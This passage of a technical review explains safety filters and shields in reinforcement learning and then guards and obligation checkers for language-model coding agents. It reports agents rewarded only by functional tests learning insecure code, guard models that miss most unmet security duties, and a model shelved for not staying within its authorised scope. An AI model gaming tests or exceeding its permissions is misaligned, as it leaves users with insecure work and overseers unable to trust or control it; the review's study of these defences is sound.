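If the reward is credited to the proposed action, 0.9, the agent learns that 0.9 is as good as the executed action, 0.2, which is true as long as the filter is on. If only the executed action is credited, as Politowicz and colleagues did, the agent gets correct information about 0.2 but none about 0.9. The network still estimates a value for 0.9, and if steering further left has earned more reward up to 0.2, it may well extrapolate and give 0.9 an even higher value.

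Only a penalty gives the agent evidence against proposing 0.9. A very small penalty is enough in principle, because the agent could have earned the same reward without it by proposing 0.2 itself, but a neural network has to learn this for every state from limited data.

Alshiekh and colleagues keep a post-posed shield on after training because the agent may still propose unsafe actions, whether its rejected actions were credited or punished during training. Their agents also learn from the executed action, and can learn faster by ranking several proposals. If an agent ranks three actions and all of them are unsafe, it can make four updates from one step, one for each ranked action and one for the action the shield picked.

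### Masking, replacement and projection

How the filter chooses the executed action also affects what the agent can learn. Krasowski and colleagues compare three methods. Action masking lets the agent choose only from safe actions, like a preemptive shield. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be random or come from a backup controller. Action projection swaps it for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed.

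An example shows the difference. Steering values range from −1 (full right) to 1 (full left), and everything up to 0.2 is safe. An executed action a is worth −10(a − 0.1)² to the agent, so the best action is 0.1, which is worth 0.

| Method | Proposal of 0.5 | Proposal of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Becomes 0.2, worth −0.1 | Becomes 0.2, worth −0.1 |
| Random replacement | Becomes any safe action, worth −3.7 on average | Becomes any safe action, worth −3.7 on average |
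| Masking by rescaling | Becomes 0.1, worth 0 | Becomes 0.18, worth −0.06 |

With projection, both unsafe proposals are worth almost as much as the best action. Random replacement lowers their value enough to give the agent a good reason to propose 0.1 instead.

Krasowski and colleagues propose the rescaling method for continuous actions. It scales the whole range of proposed actions into the safe range, so different proposals still have different effects. But the method requires both ranges to have the same centre. Here the car could steer only between −0.2 and 0.2, so it could no longer turn hard right, away from the edge, even though that would be safe.

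Masking is easier when there are only a few separate actions. The software removes the unsafe ones and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If a policy gives 90% to an unsafe action and 8% and 2% to two safe ones, the mask raises the safe ones to 80% and 20%. The agent's reward does not depend on the 90%, so training may leave it unchanged, in which case the agent would choose the unsafe action nine times out of ten without the mask.

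Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a two-dimensional quadrotor (a small drone) in place. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, so each quadrotor curve is an average of 50 training runs. All three methods prevented every violation of the safety rule, whereas the agents without a filter still violated it after they had converged.

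On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it changed fewer actions than projection did. Adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and these agents outperformed the average agent without a filter. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes actions by a larger amount, so the recorded actions are less like those the agent's own policy would choose. This was most noticeable with PPO, which is designed to train on data from the current policy.

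The paper, published in a journal in 2023, was the first experimental comparison of all three methods, although a literature search had found 47 papers on learning with hard safety guarantees. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable formulation of the constraints. Projection performed worse, was harder to implement, and sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the software unable to find a safe action. Projected actions also lie on the edge of the safe range, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. But both test tasks reward the agent for staying near a balanced position, which is also the safest, so the ranking may not hold for tasks where the best actions are close to unsafe ones.

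### Filtering the environment or the policy

Projection remains popular for machines with continuous controls because it changes the agent's action as little as possible. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why agents learn poorly behind such a filter and what can help. In state x, the filter replaces a proposal u with

Φ(x, u) = the safe action ũ that minimises ½‖ũ − u‖²

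A safe proposal is its own closest safe action, so it passes through unchanged. The safe actions must form a convex set, meaning that anything between two safe actions is also safe, because otherwise there may be no single closest one. Markgraf and colleagues call this a mild assumption because engineers usually approximate the safe actions with such a set anyway. The approximation can exclude some safe actions, though. If an obstacle is straight ahead, a car could safely swerve left or right but not drive on, so a convex set has to leave out one of the swerves.

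They study actor-critic algorithms, which train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the return from the actor's actions. Training moves the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns. The designer can include the filter in this process in two ways.

In safe-environment training, the filter counts as part of the environment. The agent sends out 0.9, and the environment responds as if it had sent 0.2. The critic rates the proposals, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. For a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, with network weights θ, the direction of improvement is

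∇θπ(x) · ∇ᵤq(x, u)

or the effect of the weights on the proposal times the effect of the proposal on the critic's rating.

In safe-policy training, the filter counts as the last layer of the policy. The critic rates only the executed action u^φ, and the software calculates how this action responds to the proposal:

∇θπ(x) · ∇ᵤΦ(x, u) · ∇q(x, u^φ)

#### Why 0.5 and 0.9 look the same

Both versions have trouble when several unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the steering example, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 both become 0.2 and earn the same reward. An agent that proposes 0.9 therefore earns no more by moving to 0.5, even though 0.5 is closer to the safe range.

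In safe-environment training, an accurate critic gives every proposal above 0.2 the same rating, so its slope there is zero and the agent gets no direction for improvement. In safe-policy training, the filter keeps the executed action at 0.2 when the proposal moves from 0.9 to 0.89, so ∇ᵤΦ is zero whatever the critic's rating. In both cases, the agent keeps proposing 0.9 and driving at 0.2, even though 0.1 would be better.

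With two controls, the agent may still learn in one direction, along the edge of the safe set, but not at a corner. If steering must stay below 0.2 and braking below 0.3, the filter turns every proposal that exceeds both limits into the same pair of values, so the agent gets no guidance on either control.

An imperfect critic can help because a neural network tends to round off a sharp bend in the curve it fits, which may leave a slight slope above 0.2 for the agent to follow. Safe-policy training lacks this slope because the software calculates the filter's zero slope exactly. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more damage in safe-policy training.

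They also prove that the best achievable return is the same in both versions. Any sequence of proposals leads to the same executed actions, whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Any safe policy also remains possible when training in the safe environment, because the agent can propose that policy's actions directly. The proof applies to the best possible policies, which agents with continuous actions seldom find.

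The two versions are identical at every training step for one group of algorithms, which sample actions from learned probabilities and use a critic that rates only states. The critic rates neither the proposed action nor the executed one, so the choice between them doesn't affect it.

#### Three remedies

In safe-environment training, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

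h = w‖u − u^φ‖²

With the weight w set to 1, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 for a proposal of 0.5 and 0.7² = 0.49 for a proposal of 0.9. In the steering example, their values become −0.19 and −0.59, so the agent can now learn which proposal is closer to safe. A constant penalty would lower both values equally, so the agent still couldn't learn this difference.

A penalty in the reward does not fix safe-policy training, because the filter's slope remains zero. Earlier researchers added the squared distance directly to the quantity that the actor minimises. This pushes a proposal of 0.9 towards the edge at 0.2, but the push weakens as the proposal gets closer and disappears at the edge, so the agent never reaches 0.1. The distance also covers only the current step, so it does not account for whether the action leads to states where the filter must intervene again.

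Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties from the original proposals. If steering at 0.2 tends to cause further interventions, this penalty critic rates it worse than steering at 0.1 and can guide the agent into the interior of the safe range.

#### What the experiments found

Markgraf and colleagues tested these methods on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles, and a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows the results for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state. Each cell gives the average return, where higher is better, followed by the average number of interventions per test run. For methods with a weight w, the table uses the weight that gave the highest return of the four tested.

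| Task | Safe environment | Safe environment, penalty | Safe policy | Safe policy, distance term | Safe policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 (0.01) | −13.2 (0.03) | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.1 (1.3) | −7.5 (16.5) |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 (194) | −42.8 (46) | −66.3 (200) | −49.3 (193) | −44.3 (135) |
| Navigation | −34.2 (84) | −32.7 (80) | −51.3 (82) | −26.1 (44) | −31.0 (43) |
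| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −26.5 (23) | −13.6 (16) | −12.6 (12) |

Without remedies, safe-policy training did worse on every task except the pendulum, and some training runs failed to converge. With the better of its two remedies, it matched or outperformed safe-environment training with a penalty, but took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The figures are averages over 70 test runs (seven trained agents with ten starting seeds each), and results vary a lot between runs. Choosing the best weight after seeing the results also favours the methods that have a weight to tune.

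How often the filter intervened is the closest measure here of what the agents learned about safety. The plain safe-environment agent triggered the quadrotor's filter 194 times per run, apparently out of 200 steps. The quadrotor stayed within the safe limits, but the agent almost never proposed a safe action. Return is a poor guide to whether an agent learned to act safely. On the pendulum, the agent with the highest return triggered the filter 16.5 times per run, while an agent with a lower return almost never triggered it.

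For the battery and heat pump, a penalty weight of 1 reduced interventions from 17 to 0, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In theory, a penalty need not reduce the best achievable return, because the best safe policy never incurs it. The loss therefore probably comes from the learning process. For example, the critic's errors or exploratory noise may make the agent avoid good actions near the edge of the safe region.

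Penalties can also increase interventions. In the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, a weight of 2 raised them from 84 to 97 and lowered the return to −48.1. With A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions at random from learned probabilities, a weight of 0.5 reduced the pendulum's interventions from 170 to 0.5, but a weight of 2 reduced them only to 39. A designer has to find a suitable weight for each task by trial and error.

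The published A2C figures for the distance term in the battery and heat pump results are probably a copying error, because they match the TD3 figures to the last digit. This does not affect the results above.

### Whether filtering costs performance

An agent that needs constant correction from its filter might also do its task badly. Earlier studies of control systems reported machines that swung back and forth because the policy kept trying unsafe actions and the filter kept correcting them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run.

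They start from the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, Ω*, which corresponds to the water tank's winning region. An action is safe if every state it can lead to lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ then has two properties:

φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

The theorem makes three claims about an agent that trains behind such a filter. The agent never leaves Ω* during training. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this kind also converges with the filter in place. And if the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the same policy with the same filter satisfies

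V_executed(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε for every state s in Ω*

where V* is the best return that any perfectly safe policy can achieve. As training reduces ε towards zero, the cost of filtering disappears.

A perfect filter doesn't change the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy is still available to the agent. The filter also turns every unsafe policy into a safe one, so no filtered policy can do better than the best safe policy.

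This requires every run to start in Ω*, the environment not to change, and the rewards to be bounded. The hardest assumption to meet is that the filter is perfect. A filter that blocks some safe actions may block the ones the best policy needs. Even the tank's shield is perfect only if the flow limits in its abstraction are exact.

The theorem by Oh and colleagues is compatible with the problems that Markgraf and colleagues found. It shows what an agent can achieve if its algorithm reaches the optimum, but aliasing can stop the algorithm from getting there. The comparison is also only with other safe policies, so the agent still has to take a slower route if the fastest one is unsafe.

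They tested filtering on two tasks with a simulated car. In one, the car drives to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it follows a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. They first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe, then used them to build two filters. A value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. A rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can come to a stop without a violation.

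Across five random seeds, agents trained with the rollout-based filter had no violations while learning either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in its network, but fewer than CPO, an algorithm that limits expected violations, or ordinary training in which a violation ends the run. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as agents without one. On the circle task, agents with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a higher final return than agents trained with any other method.

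These results show that a good filter can do no harm or even help, at least on two simple tasks. They do not test the theorem exactly, because neither filter is known to be perfect. The rollout-based filter needs a simulator at every step. The violation counts cover the training of the task policy but not the earlier training of the fallback policy.

During training, Oh and colleagues store the agent's original proposal with the reward earned by the filtered action, so the agent has little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. They recommend using the same filter after training, and their guarantee covers only the policy and filter together.

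### Tests with the filter switched off

Few researchers have tested what happens when the filter is removed. Krasowski, Markgraf, Oh and their colleagues all keep it on in their evaluations. The number of interventions is only indirect evidence of how an agent would behave without it. An agent behind a perfect filter never visits a state outside the safe region. Without the filter, one unsafe action can put it in a state from which it has no experience of recovering, and further mistakes become more likely.

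Agents that rarely trigger the filter could also still have accidents without it. One of the penalised pendulum agents triggered the filter 0.07 times per run, or about once in 14 runs. The battery and heat-pump agents with no interventions completed 70 test runs, but their true intervention rate could still be about one run in 25, even if the runs are treated as independent.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this directly with an agent that controls a snake competing with another snake for apples. During training, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. The researchers then ran each trained policy for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. With the shield, all the policies performed about equally well, and the snake never lost through a collision. In the games without a shield, the agent that had trained unshielded did better than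 every agent that had trained with a shield.

This was true even for agents that received −100 for every blocked action. They had learned less about avoiding collisions than the agent that had collided. They could learn from the penalty which actions the shield blocked, but only the unshielded agent experienced what a collision did to the game. Krasowski and colleagues likewise suggest that agents without a filter may sometimes understand their environment better because they have explored unsafe actions.

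Training without a filter still does not reliably produce a safe agent. The agent needs real or simulated accidents to learn from, and it may keep having them. The unshielded agent in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* kept falling into the lava, and the Pong agent still occasionally entered the forbidden zone after the human blocking stopped.

A designer can instead withdraw the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent relies too heavily on a shield that disappears suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time. Some unsafe actions then get through, and the agent can learn from the negative rewards they earn while the shield still stops most unsafe actions.

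Such a transition brings back some of the failures the shield prevented. If an agent makes 20 unsafe proposals per run and p is 0.95, an average of one per run reaches the environment. The paper recommends fading out a shield when it is overly cautious and entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. For a car on a public road, the shield would have to be faded out in a simulator, and what the agent learns would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces accidents.

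## Prohibitions and unmet duties in language-model agents

A filter can stop an unsafe action from reaching the environment, but it has nothing to block when harm comes from something the agent fails to do. This limit matters for language-model agents, whose tasks often include duties as well as prohibitions. In such an agent, a language model acts by calling software tools, for example to run a command or edit a file, and sees the result of each call before choosing the next.

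A user or company specifies safety for these agents in a written policy, such as "never share customer data". The model already has tendencies from its training, which may include reinforcement learning. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions research that trains coding agents with test results as the reward. If the tests check only whether a program works, a working program that exposes passwords gets the same reward as one that protects them. The agent can then learn to write working code without learning to write safe code.

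Developers can add a guard that checks each tool call against the policy. Some guards apply written rules. Others, called guard models, are language models trained to judge whether an agent's behaviour is safe, much as the Blocker did for moves in Atari games.

### Security needs that the request leaves out

Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 programming tasks, to test whether coding agents meet security needs that the user never mentions. They searched the history of open-source Python projects for changes that fixed security holes. For each fix, they went back to the version before it, removed the whole affected feature, and had a language model write a request for it, describing only what the feature should do.

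Each task has functional tests and security tests. The old, vulnerable version of the feature must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both. In one task, the agent must write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. The secure version runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that the response always takes about the same time. An agent wrote a version that returned immediately in that case, and an attacker could use the difference in speed to learn which usernames exist.

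Zhao and colleagues tested four models with three agent programs each. Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent passed the most functional tests, producing working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Across all 12 combinations, the share of tasks with working and secure code ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. Telling Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent the exact type of weakness to avoid raised this share to 15.1% and slightly lowered the share with working code, to 55.4%, so most of its working code was still insecure.

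### Forbidden actions and obligations

Feng, Zhang and colleagues used SusVibes in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (October 2026) to find out how often such failures come from omissions. They call an action forbidden if it violates a safety requirement, such as sending a secret key to an unauthorised outside service. An obligation is a safety-critical action that the agent is required to take but has not taken. For example, an agent may need to use a secret key during a task, but it must not leave the key behind afterwards.

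In one run, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups. The option worked, and no single tool call was forbidden. But the agent finished without making the server reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie stayed valid for longer than intended.

Feng and colleagues analysed runs by two models, counting only the runs that passed the functional tests. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

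| Model | Unsafe runs | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unmet obligation | Share of unsafe runs without a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.77% | 30.00% | 56.92% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.82% | 33.52% | 45.60% | 56% |

The GLM-5.3 percentages correspond to 105 unsafe runs out of every 130. Of these, 39 contained a forbidden action. If every unsafe run had a forbidden action, an unmet obligation or both, as the labelling scheme implies, the other 66 were unsafe only because of an unmet obligation, and blocking every forbidden action would not have made them safe.

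The unsafe rates come from the benchmark's tests, but the split between the two kinds of failure comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that labelled each unsafe run. Feng and colleagues report no human check of these labels. They report human checks of two other parts of their work, but those provide little evidence about whether the split is right.

The split also depends on how one describes a fault. The Django function returned too early, which sounds like a forbidden action, but it also lacked a dummy check, which sounds like an unmet obligation. A labeller who tends to see faults as missing safeguards will report more unmet obligations. A forgotten key or temporary file is more clearly an unmet obligation, because creating it may have been proper. SusVibes also contains only features in which a programmer had once left a security hole, so the percentages do not describe ordinary programming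 work.

### Recognising what is missing

To test whether guard models can find unmet obligations, Feng and colleagues collected 5,684 runs by four models on programming and command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out runs that might contain obligations and drafted a list of the obligations in each. Two experienced software engineers then corrected the lists independently, agreeing on the complete list in 82.2% of cases before discussing their differences. They discarded ambiguous runs. The resulting benchmark, ObligationBench, has 120 runs with a total of 339 unmet obligations and 120 runs with none.

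Feng and colleagues also trained their own guard, ObligationGuard, from the small model Qwen3-8B. They had GPT-5.6 Sol invent tasks together with the obligations that should remain unmet, then write 40,000 imaginary runs to match. In one task, the agent has to recover invoices from an encrypted backup too large for the computer's memory. It therefore needs a decrypted copy on disk until the last stage of the recovery, and must delete the copy afterwards because other users' programs could read it. Forbidding the copy would make the task impossible, so protecting the data requires a duty to delete the copy.

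The next table gives the results for all the models. "Found" is the share of the 339 obligations that the model identified. "Correct" is the share of its predictions that were right, counting only runs with obligations. "Complete" is the share of those runs in which the model's list had no errors or omissions, and "no false alarm" is the share of the other 120 runs in which it correctly listed nothing.

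| Model | Found | Correct | Complete | No false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 73.5% | 9.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 86.6% | 9.2% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.6% | 78.1% | 5.8% | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 90.1% | 10.0% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.0% | 81.4% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.4% | 83.1% | 6.7% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.9% | 71.0% | 1.7% | 84.2% |
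| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.0% | 85.9% | 0.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 51.5% | 0.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.7% | 58.9% | 1.7% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.6% | 3.0% | 0% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (guard model) | 5.6% | 40.4% | 0.8% | 83.3% |
| AgentDoG1.5-Qwen3.5-4B (guard model) | 1.8% | 17.7% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B (guard model) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 83.0% | 21.7% | 89.2% |

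Most of the larger models were usually right when they named an obligation, but they missed more than half of the obligations. Apart from one small general model, the three existing guard models did worst. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to training that concentrates on forbidden actions. Some of the guard models were also built for a different task. Qwen3Guard, for instance, was designed to classify prompts and responses, not to list missing actions.

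GPT-5.6 Sol found fewer than half of the obligations, even though it had drafted the lists that the engineers corrected. The engineers may have added many obligations, or the model may have performed better with the drafting instructions. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about its unchecked labels for the SusVibes runs. That job was easier, though, because the model only had to explain failures that the tests had already detected.

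Obligations were harder to spot when they arose early. On average, the five models found 42.8% of obligations when the earliest one arose at most four actions before the end of the run, but only 25.5% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end. When five obligations were open at once, no model produced a complete and correct list. A guard of this kind is therefore least reliable on long, complicated tasks.

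### Advice at the first attempt to finish

Feng and colleagues then tested whether these lists help an agent. They ran a Qwen3.8-27B agent on all 186 SusVibes tasks and intervened when it first tried to finish. The agent received either no advice, a general reminder to recheck security, or a guard model's list of unmet obligations. It could then continue working but received advice only once.

| Advice | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
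|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| General reminder | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 7.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.3% | 9.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| ObligationGuard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

The SusVibes results are the strongest evidence in the paper because they are scored by the benchmark's own tests rather than by a language model. With ObligationGuard, the number of working and secure solutions rose from 12 to 28. In 16 cases, the agent repaired code that worked but was insecure. The general reminder added only three secure solutions, so the specific list clearly helped. ObligationGuard's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is less certain because it is only five tasks.

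Even with the advice, 22 of the 50 working solutions were insecure. The agent could also ignore the list and finish anyway.

### When a duty can become a prohibition

Blocking bad actions forces an agent to perform a required one only if no other action is left. The water tank's valve has two settings, so blocking "open" closes it. A coding agent can write almost any command, so a guard could reject thousands without the agent ever writing the one that deletes the decrypted file.

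Some duties are easy to restate as prohibitions because they have to come before a particular action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule for destructive actions, which can be written as

G(destructive(a) → O approved(a))

where O means "at some earlier time". The duty to obtain approval becomes a ban on acting without it. The same work has similar rules for payments, for sending data outside, for switching off protections and for controlling devices.

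A duty that comes after an action is harder. "Delete the file eventually" is a liveness requirement, like the tank's duty to supply hot water, and as long as the run continues, the agent could still fulfil it. The end of the run settles the matter, so a designer can forbid the agent to finish too early:

G(finish → ¬exposed)

Here "exposed" means that the decrypted file still exists. Finishing while the file exists is then an unsafe action, which an ordinary shield can block.

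This works only if finishing is an action that the guard can intercept. A run can also end because the computer crashes or the agent reaches its step limit, which was 200 in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, and no guard on the "finish" action can prevent that. An agent that never fulfils its duty may carry on until the limit. The ban also does not prevent earlier harm, such as someone reading the file while the agent is still working.

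The guard must also be able to check whether the agent has fulfilled the duty. Software can easily check whether a file exists, but checking that a server rejects every expired session takes a security test, which a user who never thought of the requirement will not have written. A guard model could do the checking instead, but its errors would then affect when the agent may stop. ObligationGuard listed no obligations for 14% of the runs with unmet obligations, so it would have let those agents finish. It also listed at least one obligation for 11% of the runs with none, so it would have kept those agents working on nonexistent duties.

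Where the policy concerns a few measurable things, ordinary software can work out what an agent still owes. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes such a system for assistants in cars. It translates the policy into rules, predicts the state of the car after the actions that the assistant proposes, and lists the corrections that the rules then require:

owed = required − already done − already proposed

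For example, the policy might require closed windows when the air conditioning is on. If two windows are open and the assistant proposes to switch on the air conditioning and close one of them, the software reports that the assistant still has to close the other. The software marks a value as unknown when it cannot predict an action's effect. The accuracy of its list of unmet duties therefore depends on the accuracy of the translated policy and of its information about the car.

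Another approach attaches the duty to the permission. In an example from *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the company's head of information security. The system returns this duty to the agent along with the result of the installation. According to the same paper, the established policy languages Rego and Cedar cannot express obligations. A later check is still needed because an agent can accept a duty without fulfilling it.

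Agents that complete more of their tasks may also be more inclined to exceed their permissions. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The model had become less likely to stop before reaching a complete solution, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, although OpenAI had not yet established the cause of the problem. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

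### Rules that users write

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which users write their own rules for agents. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or carry out a specified action. For example, one rule requires the user to confirm any money transfer to someone who is not a verified family member.

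Finishing is one of the events that can trigger a rule, so AgentSpec can express some duties. A rule for the invoice task, which is not one of Wang and colleagues' examples, could take this form:

trigger: the agent tries to finish

check: the decrypted file still exists

enforce: delete the file

The software would perform the duty itself instead of waiting for the agent. This suits duties that a single known command can fulfil. It would not help with the missing session check in Rdiffweb, where the duty is to write new code.

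Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, mostly using rules that prohibit actions. They wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in each test set.

| Agent | Test | Result with handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 750 risky instructions of 25 types | The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run |
| Simulated household robot | Ten kinds of hazard, such as fire and electric shock | Completed hazardous tasks fell to 0% in every category, from as much as 79% |
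| Self-driving software | Eight scenarios with a traffic violation or a stuck car | No failures |

Wang and colleagues report a share of more than 90% for the coding agent, but 333 out of 422 is 79%. The difference seems to come from two types of instruction for which the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. Without those two types, the share is 91%. Wang and colleagues then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

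The household robot completed fewer of its safe tasks with the rules (54.26%) than without them (58.62%). The rules added little computing time, since checking one took less than 3 milliseconds and an average run lasted 10 to 25 seconds. The good safety results show that the language can express the necessary rules, but they are weaker evidence about unforeseen risks, because the rules' writers knew what the tests contained. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a newer system, FORGE, whose rules can also trace how one event led to another and cover several agents at once.

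Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the coding agent, o1 received a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and its rules caught 87.26% of the rest. For self-driving, it received no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. The household figures are unclear because the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, which is what recall normally measures.

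Some of these rules were too narrow, protecting only the system files named in the examples and not similar ones. A rule meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids was too broad. It banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.
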